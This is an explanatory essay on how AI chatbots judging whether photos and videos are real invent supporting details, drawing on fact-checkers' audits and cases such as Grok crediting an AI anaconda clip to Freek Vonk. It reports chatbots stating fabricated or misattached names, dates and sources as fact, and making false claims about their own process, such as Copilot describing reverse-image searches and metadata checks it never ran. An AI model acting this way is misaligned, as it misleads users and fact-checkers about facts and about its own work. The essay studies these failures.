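# Confabulated Specifics in AI Answers and How They Differ from Misclassification

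## Wrong verdicts and invented support

People now routinely ask AI chatbots whether a photograph or video is real. The chatbot usually gives a *verdict* on whether it is genuine and supports that verdict with details such as who took it, where and when, or which news outlet published it. Each checkable detail of this sort is a *specific*.

A chatbot's verdict and the details it gives in support can be wrong independently. A chatbot that calls a fake video genuine has made a *misclassification*, the kind of mistake a spam filter makes when it lets junk mail through. If the chatbot also names someone as the person who filmed the video, it has made a second mistake, one that a spam filter cannot make. This is a *confabulated specific*, a detail that the chatbot presents as fact without an adequate basis and that is false of the case at hand.

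The AFP dispatch *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (2 June 2025) reports two cases in which a chatbot both misclassified AI-generated content and invented specifics. When fact-checkers in Uruguay showed Google's Gemini an AI-generated image of a woman, it said the image was authentic and made up details about who she was and where the picture was probably taken. Grok, xAI's chatbot on X, labelled an AI-generated video of a giant anaconda swimming in the Amazon River "genuine" and cited credible-sounding scientific expeditions. Many users then cited Grok's answer as evidence that the video was real.

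AFP did not print the details that Gemini made up. The anaconda left more of a trail.

### The anaconda video

LatestLY's *Amazon Anaconda Snake Video Real or Fake?*, an article on an Indian news site, relies on a reply that Grok posted on 8 May 2025. The clip had appeared on X that day with a Hindi caption saying that someone had seen a big anaconda in the Amazon forests. The reply, as embedded by LatestLY, describes the video as one that "appears to be original" and is "likely showing a large anaconda in the Amazon". It states that Professor Freek Vonk recorded the video during a scientific expedition in 2024. It adds that the footage fits the discovery of a new species, the northern green anaconda, and refers to "credible sources". The word "genuine", which AFP quoted, does not appear in this reply, so AFP may have been quoting another reply about the clip.

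Nearly everything in that reply exists. Vonk is a Dutch biologist at the research institute Naturalis, whose press release *Freek Vonk ontdekt nieuwe gigantische slang in de Amazone* (2024) announced his part in describing the new species. *Description of the Northern Green Anaconda (Eunectes akayima sp. nov. Serpentes; Boidae)*, by Rivas, Terra and colleagues, lists him tenth of thirteen authors. Bryan Fry, a professor at the University of Queensland, not Vonk, led the ten-day expedition into Waorani territory in Ecuador, according to the university's *Giant new snake species identified in the Amazon* (2024). Live Science's *Never-before-seen footage captures moment scientists find new, giant anaconda species in Amazon* dates the sampling to 2022, not 2024. Vonk did once dive with an enormous anaconda, but that was the year before the announcement, in a river in Brazil, which Live Science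 does not list in the northern species' range.

So the reply merges the naming of a species, Fry's expedition and Vonk's dive. Grok may not have been the first to merge them. The Jerusalem Post's *Video of an 8-meter, 200-kilogram green anaconda in the Amazon*, a sponsored article, tells much the same story, in which Vonk leads a team into a secluded Brazilian lake in 2024 and finds the new species there. If Grok drew on text like this, it repeated an existing error about the expedition. The link to this clip was false whatever Grok drew on, because the clip is AI-generated. Fact Crescendo's *Viral 'Amazon Anaconda' Video Is AI-Generated*, which examines what appears to be the same footage, points out that the snake has two heads between the seventh and ninth seconds, one of which vanishes at the tenth. The snake also floats far higher in the water than real anacondas do.

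Grok did hedge, using "appears" for the claim that the video is original and "likely" for the scene. Vonk's name and the year follow with no hedge of their own ("recorded by Professor Freek Vonk"), so a reader can take them as part of the guess or as settled fact. LatestLY's article states as fact that the footage comes from Vonk's 2024 expedition. Its subheading attributes this to "experts", but the article names no expert besides Vonk and quotes only Grok.

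Vonk's name in this reply is a *misattached specific* because it refers to a real person who has no connection to the case. A *fabricated specific* refers to something that does not exist. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), by DFRLab, a research group that studies online disinformation, has examples of both. In June 2025, an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport circulated as footage of Ben Gurion Airport near Tel Aviv. Some of Grok's replies cited lettering in the video that read "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport". Those words are fabricated specifics, since the only lettering in the video reads "Tel Aviv", in Arabic. Other replies attributed the damage to the Houthi missile attack of 4 May. That is a misattached specific, since the attack on the airport was real but had nothing to do with the video.

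The difference matters to anyone checking an answer. A search for a made-up photographer finds nothing, which is a warning. A search for Freek Vonk and anacondas finds a press release, a scientific paper and a dive video, all of which seem to support Grok's answer. Only the connection to the clip is false, and people rarely publish web pages to say that someone didn't film a particular clip.

AI answers can also attach details from one event to an authentic photograph of another. *Grok, is that Gaza?* (Orsini and Mahieddine, 2025) describes a photograph of Mariam Dawwas, an emaciated nine-year-old girl, taken by an AFP photographer in Gaza City on 2 August 2025. Grok's replies identified her as another real child, Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old in Yemen, and dated the picture to October 2018. People on X then accused Aymeric Caron, a French lawmaker who had posted the photograph, of spreading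 disinformation.

### Four combinations

The verdict and the support can each be right or wrong, which gives four combinations. Here, support is "sound" if every detail in it is true and every source it cites exists, even if it doesn't prove anything.

Later in May 2025, X users asked Grok about a different snake clip, in which dozens of anacondas, some seemingly close to 100 feet long, swim below a helicopter. *Viral Video Captures Helicopter View Of 'Anaconda River'* (Rahul M, 2025) quotes a reply in which Grok rightly called the clip likely AI-generated. Grok also gave sound reasons, which were that snakes do not usually float on the surface like that and that the images are suspiciously smooth.

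Another reply about the helicopter clip also called it fake, but added that a 26-foot northern green anaconda "was discovered in 2024". Scientists announced a new species that year, and the very large female that the University of Queensland describes measured 6.3 metres, a little under 21 feet. Twenty-six feet is about eight metres, the length The Jerusalem Post gives for the snake in Vonk's video. The error is small and supports an aside (that such giants are possible) more than the verdict, but a grader who checked only whether the reply called the clip real or fake would give it full marks.

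A wrong verdict can come with true supporting details. When an AI-generated video showed buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv after a supposed Iranian strike, Grok repeatedly replied that it appeared real and, as DFRLab found, relied on current reporting from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. The reporting was factual but did not establish whether the clip was authentic. If a reply had claimed that CBS broadcast the footage, that claim would have been a misattached specific.

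A chatbot can also give a wrong verdict without inventing any details. Eugenio, Romero and Chopra (2025) reported that a chatbot failed to recognise a viral photograph of a Philippine lawmaker as a fabrication, although it had generated the image itself. In the same investigation, AFP found that Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot both identified a synthetic picture of a protest in Pakistan-administered Kashmir as genuine. AFP mentions no made-up names or dates in either case, so judging by the report, both are plain misclassifications.

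| | Sound support, or none | Invented support |
|---|---|---|
| **Right verdict** | Helicopter clip called AI-generated because the snakes float unnaturally | Helicopter clip called fake, with a "26-foot" snake "discovered in 2024" |
| **Wrong verdict** | Collapsing buildings called real, with true news reports about the war | Anaconda clip called original, with Vonk as the man who recorded it |

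Accuracy on the verdict, the share of pictures that a chatbot judges correctly, is the total of the top row. The frequency of invented support is the total of the right-hand column. Neither total determines the other. Suppose two models each judge 70 of 100 pictures correctly. One never gives a detail it cannot support, and the other credits an imaginary photographer in all 100 answers. The second model could improve its accuracy to 95 per cent and still invent a photographer in every answer.

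Whether a verdict is correct also depends on the question. Some of Grok's replies placed the wrecked airport in Beirut. "No, this is Beirut" correctly rules out Ben Gurion Airport, but it is wrong if the user wanted to know whether the video was real. The supposed "Beirut Airport" lettering is invented in both cases.

### How a model writes its answer

Chatbots such as Gemini and Grok run on *vision-language models*, which take images and text as input and produce text. A typical model cuts the picture into small patches and splits the user's question into tokens (words or pieces of words), then turns each patch and token into a list of numbers. From these numbers it computes a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again with the longer text as input. This repeats until the model produces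 a token that marks the end of the answer.

This loop has no step for looking up facts. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as statistical pattern completion without built-in fact-checking. Once an answer contains the words "recorded by Professor", a surname is by far the most likely continuation, and in a text about giant anacondas in the Amazon, Vonk's is a likely one. An admission that nobody knows who recorded the clip would have had to start several words earlier. Everything in Grok's post of 8 May could have come from the caption and press coverage of the new species, without any information from the video itself.

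Many chatbots also search the web and add what they find to the model's input, which can help a great deal. X lets users attach correcting notes to misleading posts. DFRLab first saw such a note under the airport video at 2:39 one afternoon, and Grok was citing it by 2:40. But the model processes retrieved text in the same loop as everything else, and some of Grok's later replies still described the footage as apparently real.

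A model can also decline to answer or reply that the answer cannot be determined, which is called *abstention*. It can abstain on one part of a question while answering another, for example by judging a clip to be real but saying that it cannot tell who filmed it. Grok can abstain. DFRLab reviewed more than 170 of its replies about a viral post asserting that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli asset living safely in Israel, and found that Grok consistently described the claim as impossible to verify. Chatbots in general do not seem to abstain so readily. AFP cites a study of eight AI search tools by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, which found them generally poor at declining questions they could not answer accurately.

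One possible explanation for invented details is *sycophancy*, a shift in a model's answer toward what the user appears to believe, beyond what the evidence justifies. A *belief cue* is anything in the prompt that suggests such a belief. The news cases point both ways. AAP's *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo* describes a user who asked whether a photograph of a girl in Gaza was from 2014. Grok began its reply with "Yes" and identified her as a Yazidi girl fleeing the Islamic State group on Mount Sinjar in Iraq, which looks like sycophancy. But DW's *Fact check* (2025) quotes Grok's answer to another user, who asked only what year some pictures of a starving child in Gaza were from. Grok answered that they were from 2016, in a hospital in Hodeida, Yemen, though the question contained no belief cue about the year or country. And the man who posted the airport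 video and insisted it was real tagged Grok himself, and its reply contradicted him. Single replies can't show whether sycophancy was the cause, because nobody knows what the model would have written about the same picture under a different prompt.

### The word "confabulation"

People usually call false output from a language model a "hallucination". *Hallucination or Confabulation?* (Smith, Greaves and Panch, 2023) argues for changing the metaphor. De Boer and colleagues give the main reason, which is that a hallucination is a false perception, and a model that makes up a reference has not perceived anything.

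"Confabulation" comes from the Latin *fabula*, a story, and entered medicine through Korsakoff's descriptions of patients with amnesia. The review *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* recounts that in 1901 Bonhoeffer separated spontaneous, dream-like inventions from "confabulations of embarrassment", which patients use to cover a gap in memory when someone asks them a question. *Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti, 2017) gives the example of Henry, who has frontal brain damage and says he has been married for four months, though it has been 30 years. When someone asks how he can have four children after four months, he says that they are adopted, which is also untrue. He is not lying, because he believes what he says, and he fills the gaps with whatever is plausible given the rest of his account.

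Confabulated memories are often hard to spot. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* describes a patient, MG, who told a radiologist that he had come to the hospital that day with a friend, and that the friend's neurologist had noticed MG was also unwell and sent him for a scan. The friend did not exist, but the radiologist suspected nothing. Much of the material in such stories is real: habits, over-learned facts and true memories that the patient moves to the wrong time. In content, this is close to what Grok's reply did with Vonk.

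Clinicians and philosophers disagree about how to define confabulation. Older definitions require it to be false. Bortolotti prefers to call it ill-grounded, because a patient without access to the relevant memory may say something true by accident. Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, rejects both criteria and argues that a memory is confabulated when it does not causally depend in the right way on an earlier experience.

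AI researchers then gave the word "confabulation" several meanings. Farquhar and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use it only for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct variant of the KRAS protein, G12C, and sometimes G12D, under identical instructions. Their definition excludes errors that a model makes consistently, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception.

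Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, define confabulation in almost the opposite way. They put a question to a model in many equivalent phrasings, with varied instructions and sampling settings. If any version gets the correct answer, they call the original error a "semantic illusion". They call it a confabulation only if every version fails and none of the answers expresses uncertainty. On this test the sotorasib error is not a confabulation, because the model sometimes gets it right. The label also depends on how many versions the researchers try, because another version can remove an error from the confabulation class but cannot put it back. Researchers disagree even about standard examples. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people and models tend to answer "two", although it was Noah's ark. Kim and colleagues use this to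 illustrate semantic illusion, while de Boer and colleagues list it under confabulation.

Another use of "confabulation" is closer to *fabula* and means inventing things. In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, Marín (2026) applies the term to made-up institutions and mechanisms, but not to errors that stay within the right frame, such as naming Sydney as the capital of Australia. *Black Box Warning*, a paper for infectious-disease doctors, uses the word most loosely, for any coherent and confident statement that is incorrect. Under that definition, every confident misclassification would be a confabulation.

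The photograph of the girl in Gaza shows how much the choice of definition matters. An Associated Press photographer took it in Gaza City on 26 July 2025. In one reply reported by DW, Grok dated it to 10 August 2014 and placed it near Sinjar mountain. Another version, which AAP found on Facebook, gave 13 August and the border crossing in Fishkhabour. Both versions identified the girl as Yazidi and gave the same month, but the day and place differed. Farquhar and colleagues' definition would cover the wrong day but not the misidentification of the girl. Kim and colleagues' definition might cover the misidentification if someone tested rephrased prompts, though a "likely" in the wrong place could count as expressed uncertainty and exclude the answer.

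From here on, "confabulation" keeps its narrative sense and applies to single details. A confabulated specific is a detail that the model presents as fact without an adequate basis and that is false of the case at hand. It may be fabricated or misattached, and it may or may not change when someone asks again. Unlike Bortolotti's definition, this one requires falsehood, which excludes lucky guesses. They are excluded because a fact-checker can establish that Vonk did not record the clip, but cannot tell from the text of an answer whether a correct name came from knowledge or luck.

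To an observer, language models and patients who confabulate both fill gaps coherently, but the processes behind this differ. De Boer and colleagues point out that a language model has no episodic memory and no monitoring system of the kind that brain damage impairs. The phrase "without intent to deceive" is informative about Henry, who could have lied, but much less so about a program that completes text. Patients and models also respond differently to correction. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* reports that patients who confabulate feel sure of their memories and resist being confronted with the truth. Grok eventually posted a reply recognising its mistake about Mariam Dawwas, but the next day it placed her in Yemen again. Conviction is a poor explanation for that. Louis de Diesbach, a researcher in the ethics of technology, gave Orsini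 and Mahieddine the simpler explanation that telling a model its answer is wrong changes neither its training data nor the tuning that followed.

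## What fact-checkers found in deployed chatbots

Most of the mistakes described so far became known because they spread on social media, so they are a poor guide to how chatbots usually behave. Three organisations have tested chatbots more systematically by asking several of them prepared questions and checking the answers. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism used authentic press photographs. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, used AI-generated videos. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, used whatever claims its reporters were checking at the time.

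### Ten press photographs

In the summer of 2025 the Tow Center tested seven models: two versions of ChatGPT and one each of Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. According to the Columbia Journalism Review article *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos*, the researchers gave each model ten photographs of news events by agency photojournalists and asked it to confirm whether each picture was real and identify its location, date and source. A fact-checker could have found all of this fairly quickly with a reverse image search, which looks for copies of a picture on the web. They counted an answer on provenance as correct only if the location, date and photographer were all right. Of 280 answers, 14 met that standard.

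Most of those 14 correct answers probably came from GPT-5, the newest of the seven models, which got the full provenance right just over a quarter of the time. If the researchers divided their queries evenly, each model answered 40, so GPT-5 gave about 11 of the correct answers and the other six models together gave about three.

With the occasional exception of GPT-5, the models seemed to describe the picture in words, search the web for that description and refine the search from there. Perplexity correctly identified the place, date and photographer of a picture of people walking through floodwater in Valencia this way, using a Spanish-looking number plate, the style of the buildings and the colour of the mud. It was the only one of the ten pictures that Perplexity got right. Grok used many of the same clues but gave too much weight to a shirt that read "Venice Beach", and placed the flood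 in Venice, Italy.

One description can also fit many pictures. An older ChatGPT model, o4-mini-high, mistook a kitchen wrecked by an earthquake in Morocco for one damaged by shelling in Ukraine, because both have a partly collapsed ceiling. Most of the models recognised the Vatican in a photograph of Pope Leo but mistook him for a predecessor, usually Francis, and also got the date and photographer wrong. CJR suggests the models may have chosen Francis because they had learned from many more pictures of him.

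Chatbots invent evidence that a picture is fake as well as evidence that it is real. Every model called at least one of the ten photographs AI-generated, and o4-mini-high did so with six. They often justified this by falsely stating that no news outlet had published the picture. GPT-5 rejected a Reuters photographer's picture of destruction in Gaza, saying that "a thorough reverse search" had not found it at outlets or agencies such as Reuters.

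GPT-5's remark about its thorough search is a *process claim*, a statement by a model about what it did to reach its answer. GPT-5 sometimes seemed to run reverse image searches, so the remark may be partly true. Copilot's process claims about a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar were false. Copilot wrote that it had read the metadata that a camera stores in an image file, but the researchers had uploaded a screenshot, which contained none. It also wrote that it had run the picture through Google Lens, TinEye and Yandex, used a Bellingcat tool that analyses shadows, and searched US Copyright Office records. According to its answer, these checks confirmed that someone named John Smith had taken the picture on 23 June 2025 at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow.

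The cathedral is a misattached specific. John Smith is harder to classify, since many people have that name and some of them surely take photographs, but nothing suggests that Copilot's answer referred to any of them. The process claims make the name more convincing because six methods supposedly agree on it. They are also harder to check than a photographer's name, since a user usually can't tell whether a chatbot ran a search.

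The Tow Center asked models for a place, a date and a source, so any full answer had to include specifics. Models could still decline to answer, but they did so less often when the researchers switched on "Deep Research" or "Extended Thinking", modes in which a model searches or reasons for longer. The additional answers were not necessarily correct.

### Twenty Sora videos

*AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) describes how NewsGuard tested three chatbots using only fake videos. Analysts used Sora, OpenAI's video generator, to make 20 videos illustrating claims that NewsGuard had already found to be false. Sora adds a moving logo to its videos, and the analysts removed it from one copy of each video with a free online tool. They uploaded both copies to Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini and asked "is this real" and "is this AI-generated" about each one. Each chatbot therefore gave 40 answers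 about videos without the logo and 40 about videos with it.

| | Failures without the logo | Failures with the logo |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95% (38 of 40) | 30% |
| ChatGPT | 92.5% (37 of 40) | 7.5% |
| Gemini | 78% (31 of 40) | 0% |

The analysts had made the videos themselves, so a search could not find an earlier copy with a credit or a debunking. The chatbots had to rely on how the frames looked and what they could find online about the claim. Alon Yamin, who runs the AI-detection company Copyleaks, told Eugenio and colleagues that chatbots lack the specialised visual understanding needed to spot generated images. That would explain the wrong verdicts, but not the details that came with some of them.

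For example, one video showed an immigration agent arresting a six-year-old. ChatGPT and Gemini both placed the arrest at the US-Mexico border and told the analysts that it was confirmed by, or consistent with, "news sources". Another video, which still had its Sora logo, illustrated the false claim that Pakistan had transferred ten Chinese-made fighter jets to Iran. Grok described it as apparently "a news segment from Sora News", an outlet that does not exist. Grok had presumably taken the name from the logo, which was the best available evidence that the video was fake.

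An OpenAI spokesman acknowledged to NewsGuard that ChatGPT "does not have the ability to determine whether content is AI-generated". If so, ChatGPT should have said that it could not judge the videos. It disclosed this limitation in 2.5 per cent of the tests, Gemini in 10 per cent and Grok in 13 per cent. Disclosing it more often would not have improved ChatGPT's score, because NewsGuard counted every refusal as a failure to inform the user that the video was AI-generated. A chatbot that replied "I can't tell" to all 40 questions would have failed 100 per cent of the tests, a worse result than Grok's.

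NewsGuard's reasoning makes sense for measuring how often chatbots catch fakes, but it puts the most careful kind of answer in the same category as the least careful, which is a problem for anyone studying invented support.

### Full Fact's list of errors

Full Fact's audit was closer to everyday use. Starting in February 2026, whenever its reporters were about to publish a fact-check, they wrote a neutral question that a reader might reasonably ask about the claim. They put it to Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models, and again after the article appeared. In August 2026, Full Fact reported 39 major errors from the first five months.

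The number is a count of list entries, 33 from before publication and six from after, and one entry can cover up to four models. The 33 earlier entries contain about 60 wrong answers. In 16 of these entries, at least one chatbot took a fabricated or fictional scene for a real one, such as an AI-generated picture of an aircraft window or a clip from an Egyptian television series. In ten others, a chatbot gave the wrong place, date or occasion for pictures or videos. In another entry, Gemini 3.1 Pro called footage of a real market fire in the United Arab Emirates AI-generated, and it did so again after Full Fact published its article. The remaining six entries concern documents and written claims.

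Three models misidentified a video of a gas explosion in Russia as a large fire in Belfast, probably repeating the claim in the post that Full Fact was checking. Gemini 2.5 Pro misidentified a picture of a traffic jam in Armenia as the Burning Man festival in Nevada in September 2023, and it is much less likely that anyone had suggested that origin. The same model misidentified a video of a Gujarati community event in Blackburn as a parish council meeting in Handforth in December 2020. That meeting took place, and a recording of it went viral, so this is another misattached specific.

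The most detailed example is a video of a fire near Glasgow Central Station, which Grok called an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT replied that the video "matches footage first posted by Israeli outlet N12 on October 26, 2024" and located the fire in a residential building on Corkidi Street in Tel Aviv. One of the Gemini models also dated the video to October 2024. Two companies' models gave the same wrong month, which suggests that they drew on a common source, but Full Fact does not identify one.

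ChatGPT did not misidentify the fire as a missile attack, as Grok did, but the street, broadcaster and date it gave were unrelated to the video.

Other chatbots answered correctly and then added something false. One Gemini model rightly replied that there were no reports of Prince William challenging the mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, over the city's priorities. It then claimed that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and linked to fake news articles it had found as evidence. Grok correctly denied that Keir Starmer had banned Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, from the UK, but falsely reported that Mamdani had accused the country of having "lost its moral compass". After Full Fact published its article, Grok dropped the quotation and claimed instead that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York.

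Once Full Fact published its articles, the chatbots' answers often improved. All the models that had been wrong about the aircraft window now gave correct answers, and several answers on other topics cited the articles. For an AI-generated image of the Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II mission to the Moon, Grok and one Gemini model changed their answers, but two other Gemini models did not.

### The companies' replies

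Google objected that Full Fact had used out-of-date Gemini models "through a developer channel" that is not representative of how most people use AI. The channel is an API, which lets programs send requests to a model without the instructions and tools that a chatbot's website or app may add. Google also reported that when it entered the same claims on the Gemini website, the chatbot consistently debunked them.

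The first objection has some merit, since two of the three Gemini models belonged to the older 2.5 generation. But the third, Gemini 3.1 Pro, belonged to what Full Fact describes as Google's most recent generation, and it appears in seven of the 33 entries, including those about the Russian explosion and the market fire. Google's retest is weaker evidence than it seems because it took place after Full Fact had contacted the company, when the fact-checks were already online. Full Fact's own second round had already shown that models often improve once they can find the fact-check.

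X did not reply. OpenAI told Full Fact that it took the examples seriously, and made the same point about the API. It added that Full Fact's prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files, and that this mattered for interpreting the results.

A vision-language model can examine a picture only if it receives the image data. A link is just text and reveals almost nothing about what the post shows, so other software has to open it and pass the picture to the model. If that software retrieves only the post's text, the model gets the caption, which in this audit was often the very claim that Full Fact was about to debunk. An answer that the picture "appears genuine" may therefore be based only on the caption or the link.

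When given a link to an AI-generated image of an "anti-Reform" rally in Wigan, or perhaps the image itself, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified it as "the back of a bus" and ChatGPT as "the East Lancs car boot sale". These answers are so far from the image and from each other that they are easier to explain if neither model received the image than if both misread it.

OpenAI's objection is a good reason not to treat the audit as a test of ChatGPT's ability to analyze video, but it does not excuse the answer about Corkidi Street. If ChatGPT had no access to the Glasgow video, it had even less basis for matching it to an Israeli broadcaster's footage and should have said that it could not see the video.

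### What each audit counted

| | Material | Question | What counted as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tow Center, in CJR | Ten authentic photographs | Is it real, and what are its location, date and source? | Provenance: anything short of the right location, date and photographer. Verdict: calling the photograph AI-generated |
| NewsGuard, in Chomnalez and Marchl | 20 AI-generated videos | "Is this real" and "is this AI-generated" | Calling the video real, denying that it was AI-generated, or declining to answer |
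| Full Fact | Claims that its reporters were checking | A neutral question about each claim | Any "major error" |

None of the three organizations reported how many answers contained an invented specific. The 266 answers that fell short of the Tow Center's standard include refusals and answers that gave the right location but the wrong photographer. NewsGuard counts an answer that mentions "Sora News" the same as a bare "yes, this is real". Full Fact describes each error but doesn't say how many questions it asked, so nobody can calculate an error rate from its 39 entries. Its reporters also choose claims that are already misleading people, which are presumably harder for a chatbot than the average picture someone might show it.

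The verdict figures don't show whether a chatbot can tell real material from fake, because neither set of items included both. The Tow Center's photographs were all authentic, so a chatbot that called every picture real would have made no mistakes on that part of the test, while one that called everything AI-generated would have scored perfectly on NewsGuard's videos, which were all fake. Researchers would have to give a chatbot both kinds under the same conditions to measure this ability.

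The audits found invented support in answers from Grok and from Microsoft's, OpenAI's and Google's chatbots. It accompanied both correct and wrong verdicts, and included a broadcaster that does not exist and a search that never happened. The Tow Center has published its prompts and outputs, so someone could still count how many of its 280 answers contain invented support.

### One fake, several origins

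Asking a chatbot about the same picture repeatedly shows whether its details are stable. Users of X did this by accident in June 2025, when they tagged Grok 353 times under the AI-generated video of a wrecked airport and it replied 312 times. DFRLab found that Grok sometimes switched between confirming and denying the destruction within the same minute. Before other users attached a correcting note to the post, Grok confirmed in 31 per cent of its replies that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. The figure rises to 34 per cent with the replies that confirmed the damage but placed it at another airport.

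Roughly two-thirds of the early replies did not vouch for the video. Grok did better here than in NewsGuard's tests, but a single video that hundreds of people ask about doesn't represent videos in general. DFRLab's percentages measure what Grok concluded about the airport. DFRLab gives the imaginary "Gaza" and "Beirut Airport" lettering only as examples and doesn't count how often such errors occurred.

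Google Lens, which searches the web for pictures, produced an even wider range of stories about a single image. After a stabbing attack on a train at Huntingdon in England on 1 November 2025, an AI-generated picture circulated of an injured man lying in a carriage. Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery shows Huntingdon train* (2025) describes what happened when staff uploaded it several times. The AI overview, a summary that Google's software writes above the search results, gave four different origins:

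- a scene from the recent stabbing
- a still from a BBC News report, with a link to a BBC article that did not contain the image
- a promotional still from the television series *Trigger Point*
- a British Transport Police training exercise

Full Fact found no evidence for the BBC, television or training explanations, and the seats in the picture did not match those of the train involved in the attack. The television and training explanations at least imply, correctly, that the picture does not show the attack.

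Full Fact doesn't mention typing a question alongside the image. If the staff uploaded only the picture, the Google Lens overview supplied a story without being asked to confirm one. It also misidentified a second AI-generated clip, which showed a station platform, as footage of a real incident in 2017 in which a man was pushed onto the tracks at Bond Street station in London. The real footage shows a different platform, and a Tube train rather than the mainline train in the clip.

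Grok called the picture of the injured man genuine and wrote that the scene "matches eyewitness accounts" of the response by police and medics. Such accounts existed, but any plausible fake picture of a stabbing on a train would match them.

### Authentic pictures in the wrong place

Grok's answers about photographs of hunger in Gaza varied less and repeatedly named Yemen. Grok said one set of pictures came from a Yemeni hospital in 2016, but DW traced them to the Associated Press. They show Yazan, a malnourished two-year-old, with his mother at their home in Gaza City's Shati refugee camp on 23 July 2025. Grok gave the same wrong origin in other languages, including French.

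Grok also placed an AFP photographer's picture of a starving child in Gaza, taken the same month, in Yemen in 2016, according to Orsini and Mahieddine. This led people to accuse the newspaper *Libération*, which had published the photograph, of manipulation. AFP also tested its photograph of Mariam Dawwas on Le Chat, a chatbot that the French company Mistral trains partly on AFP's articles, and Le Chat placed it in Yemen, as Grok had.

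Yemen was not an absurd guess. De Diesbach told AFP that a chatbot would typically reply that such a photograph could come from Yemen, Gaza or almost any country with a famine. That answer would have been sound. Grok instead stated Yemen as fact and added a city, a hospital and a year.

AAP found a possible origin for some of the details Grok gave about another photograph, of the girl in Gaza whom it identified as Yazidi. When a user asked about the picture, Grok credited it to Rodi Said, a Reuters photographer, and dated it 11 August 2014. Said did photograph Yazidi refugees that year, and one of his pictures shows a girl of about the same age with similar features, but none of them is the photograph from Gaza. As with Freek Vonk and the anaconda, Grok named a real person whose work resembles what the picture shows.

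Resemblance is one possible cause. Adam Berry, an AI expert at the University of Technology Sydney, pointed AAP to another, xAI's standing instruction that Grok should assume "subjective viewpoints sourced from media are biased" when it searches for information on controversial questions. This instruction might make Grok more likely to reject a photograph from the front pages. It can't fully explain such errors, because Le Chat, another company's product, made a very similar one. Fact-checkers can't separate the two influences, because they can't switch the instruction off.

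On 28 February 2026, during the US and Israeli attack on Iran, a strike hit a girls' school in the southern city of Minab. DW found that a video of the aftermath was authentic and that Grok had wrongly connected footage from Minab with a 2014 terrorist attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan. A viral post on X made the same connection, but DW does not report whether Grok or the post made it first.

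The order matters because people also invent false origins for pictures. A few days after the strike, Iran's foreign minister posted an aerial photograph of graves being dug for the children. When a politician shared it, Shashank Shekhar Jha, an Indian lawyer and influencer, replied that it showed Indonesia during the Covid pandemic, in a post that drew more than 600,000 views. In *Mass burial of students in Iran*, Alt News traced the photograph to the minister's post, found it on Reuters' website and matched the site to Minab's cemetery on Google Maps. Alimardani and Rigot's *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (2026) recounts that some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora had meanwhile labelled the photograph AI-generated.

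Grok can search posts on X, so when it gives a false origin, it may be repeating a claim like Jha's or inventing one. The two replies can look identical. To tell them apart, a fact-checker has to establish what was already online when the chatbot answered, and the published cases rarely include that.

### Tests of newer models

Chatbots have done better in some recent tests, particularly with written claims. In August 2026 NPR and NewsGuard questioned them about false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that they mostly debunked the falsehoods and were less likely than search engines to spread them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. It found many reliable answers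 to 22 of these questions, but also some outdated information and missing caveats. Its "factuality" criterion combines the accuracy of claims with the avoidance of hallucination.

In *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, Postma and Ramalho (2026) tested part of a skill that neither of those tests covered, identifying pictures. In an October 2026 test for Bellingcat, an investigative journalism organisation, they gave a range of models 52 photographs that had never appeared online and asked for one set of coordinates for each. Anthropic's Opus and Fable and Google's Gemini 4 Argon performed best. The top models placed more than half of the photographs within 25 kilometres of the right spot, and several models placed at least ten within one kilometre. Since there were no published copies to find, the models had to work from the scene itself, the same approach Grok had used a year earlier when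 it inferred Venice from a shirt.

The models rarely refused. Mistral's model declined once, for lack of information in the image, and a version of GeoSeer, a commercial geolocation service, declined four times. Almost every model therefore gave coordinates for almost every photograph, and many were more than 25 kilometres off. These wrong coordinates do not count as confabulated specifics here, because the testers had asked for a single best answer and knew it might be a guess. The test also did not ask who took a picture or what event it showed, the details that chatbots most often got wrong in the Tow Center's audit or made up elsewhere.

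In September 2026, several chatbots assessed an altered photograph of a White House state dinner in which Elon Musk seems to balance cutlery on his finger. Novak (2026), in *If You Ask Grok, Elon Musk Acted Like a Jackass*, found that ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it, while Copilot replied that there was not enough evidence either way. Grok called it real, correctly gave the date, hosts and room, and added that Musk's position "matches the official seating". Most of these details are also true of the unaltered photograph, which a Getty photographer took at the dinner.

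The second case is an image of Donald Trump kissing an assistant on a golf course. Novak (2026) reports in *That Photo of Donald Trump Kissing Natalie Harp Has One Big Problem* that Claude listed several signs pointing towards a real photograph, including that the hands and fingers were "anatomically consistent". One of the woman's hands appears to have six fingers. Novak concludes that the image is probably AI-generated but leaves open the unlikely possibility that someone sharpened a blurry original with software that added the extra finger. Claude's remark about the hands would be wrong in either case, so a fact-checker can mark it as false without knowing whether the picture is fake.

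## Experiments with missing images and nonexistent things

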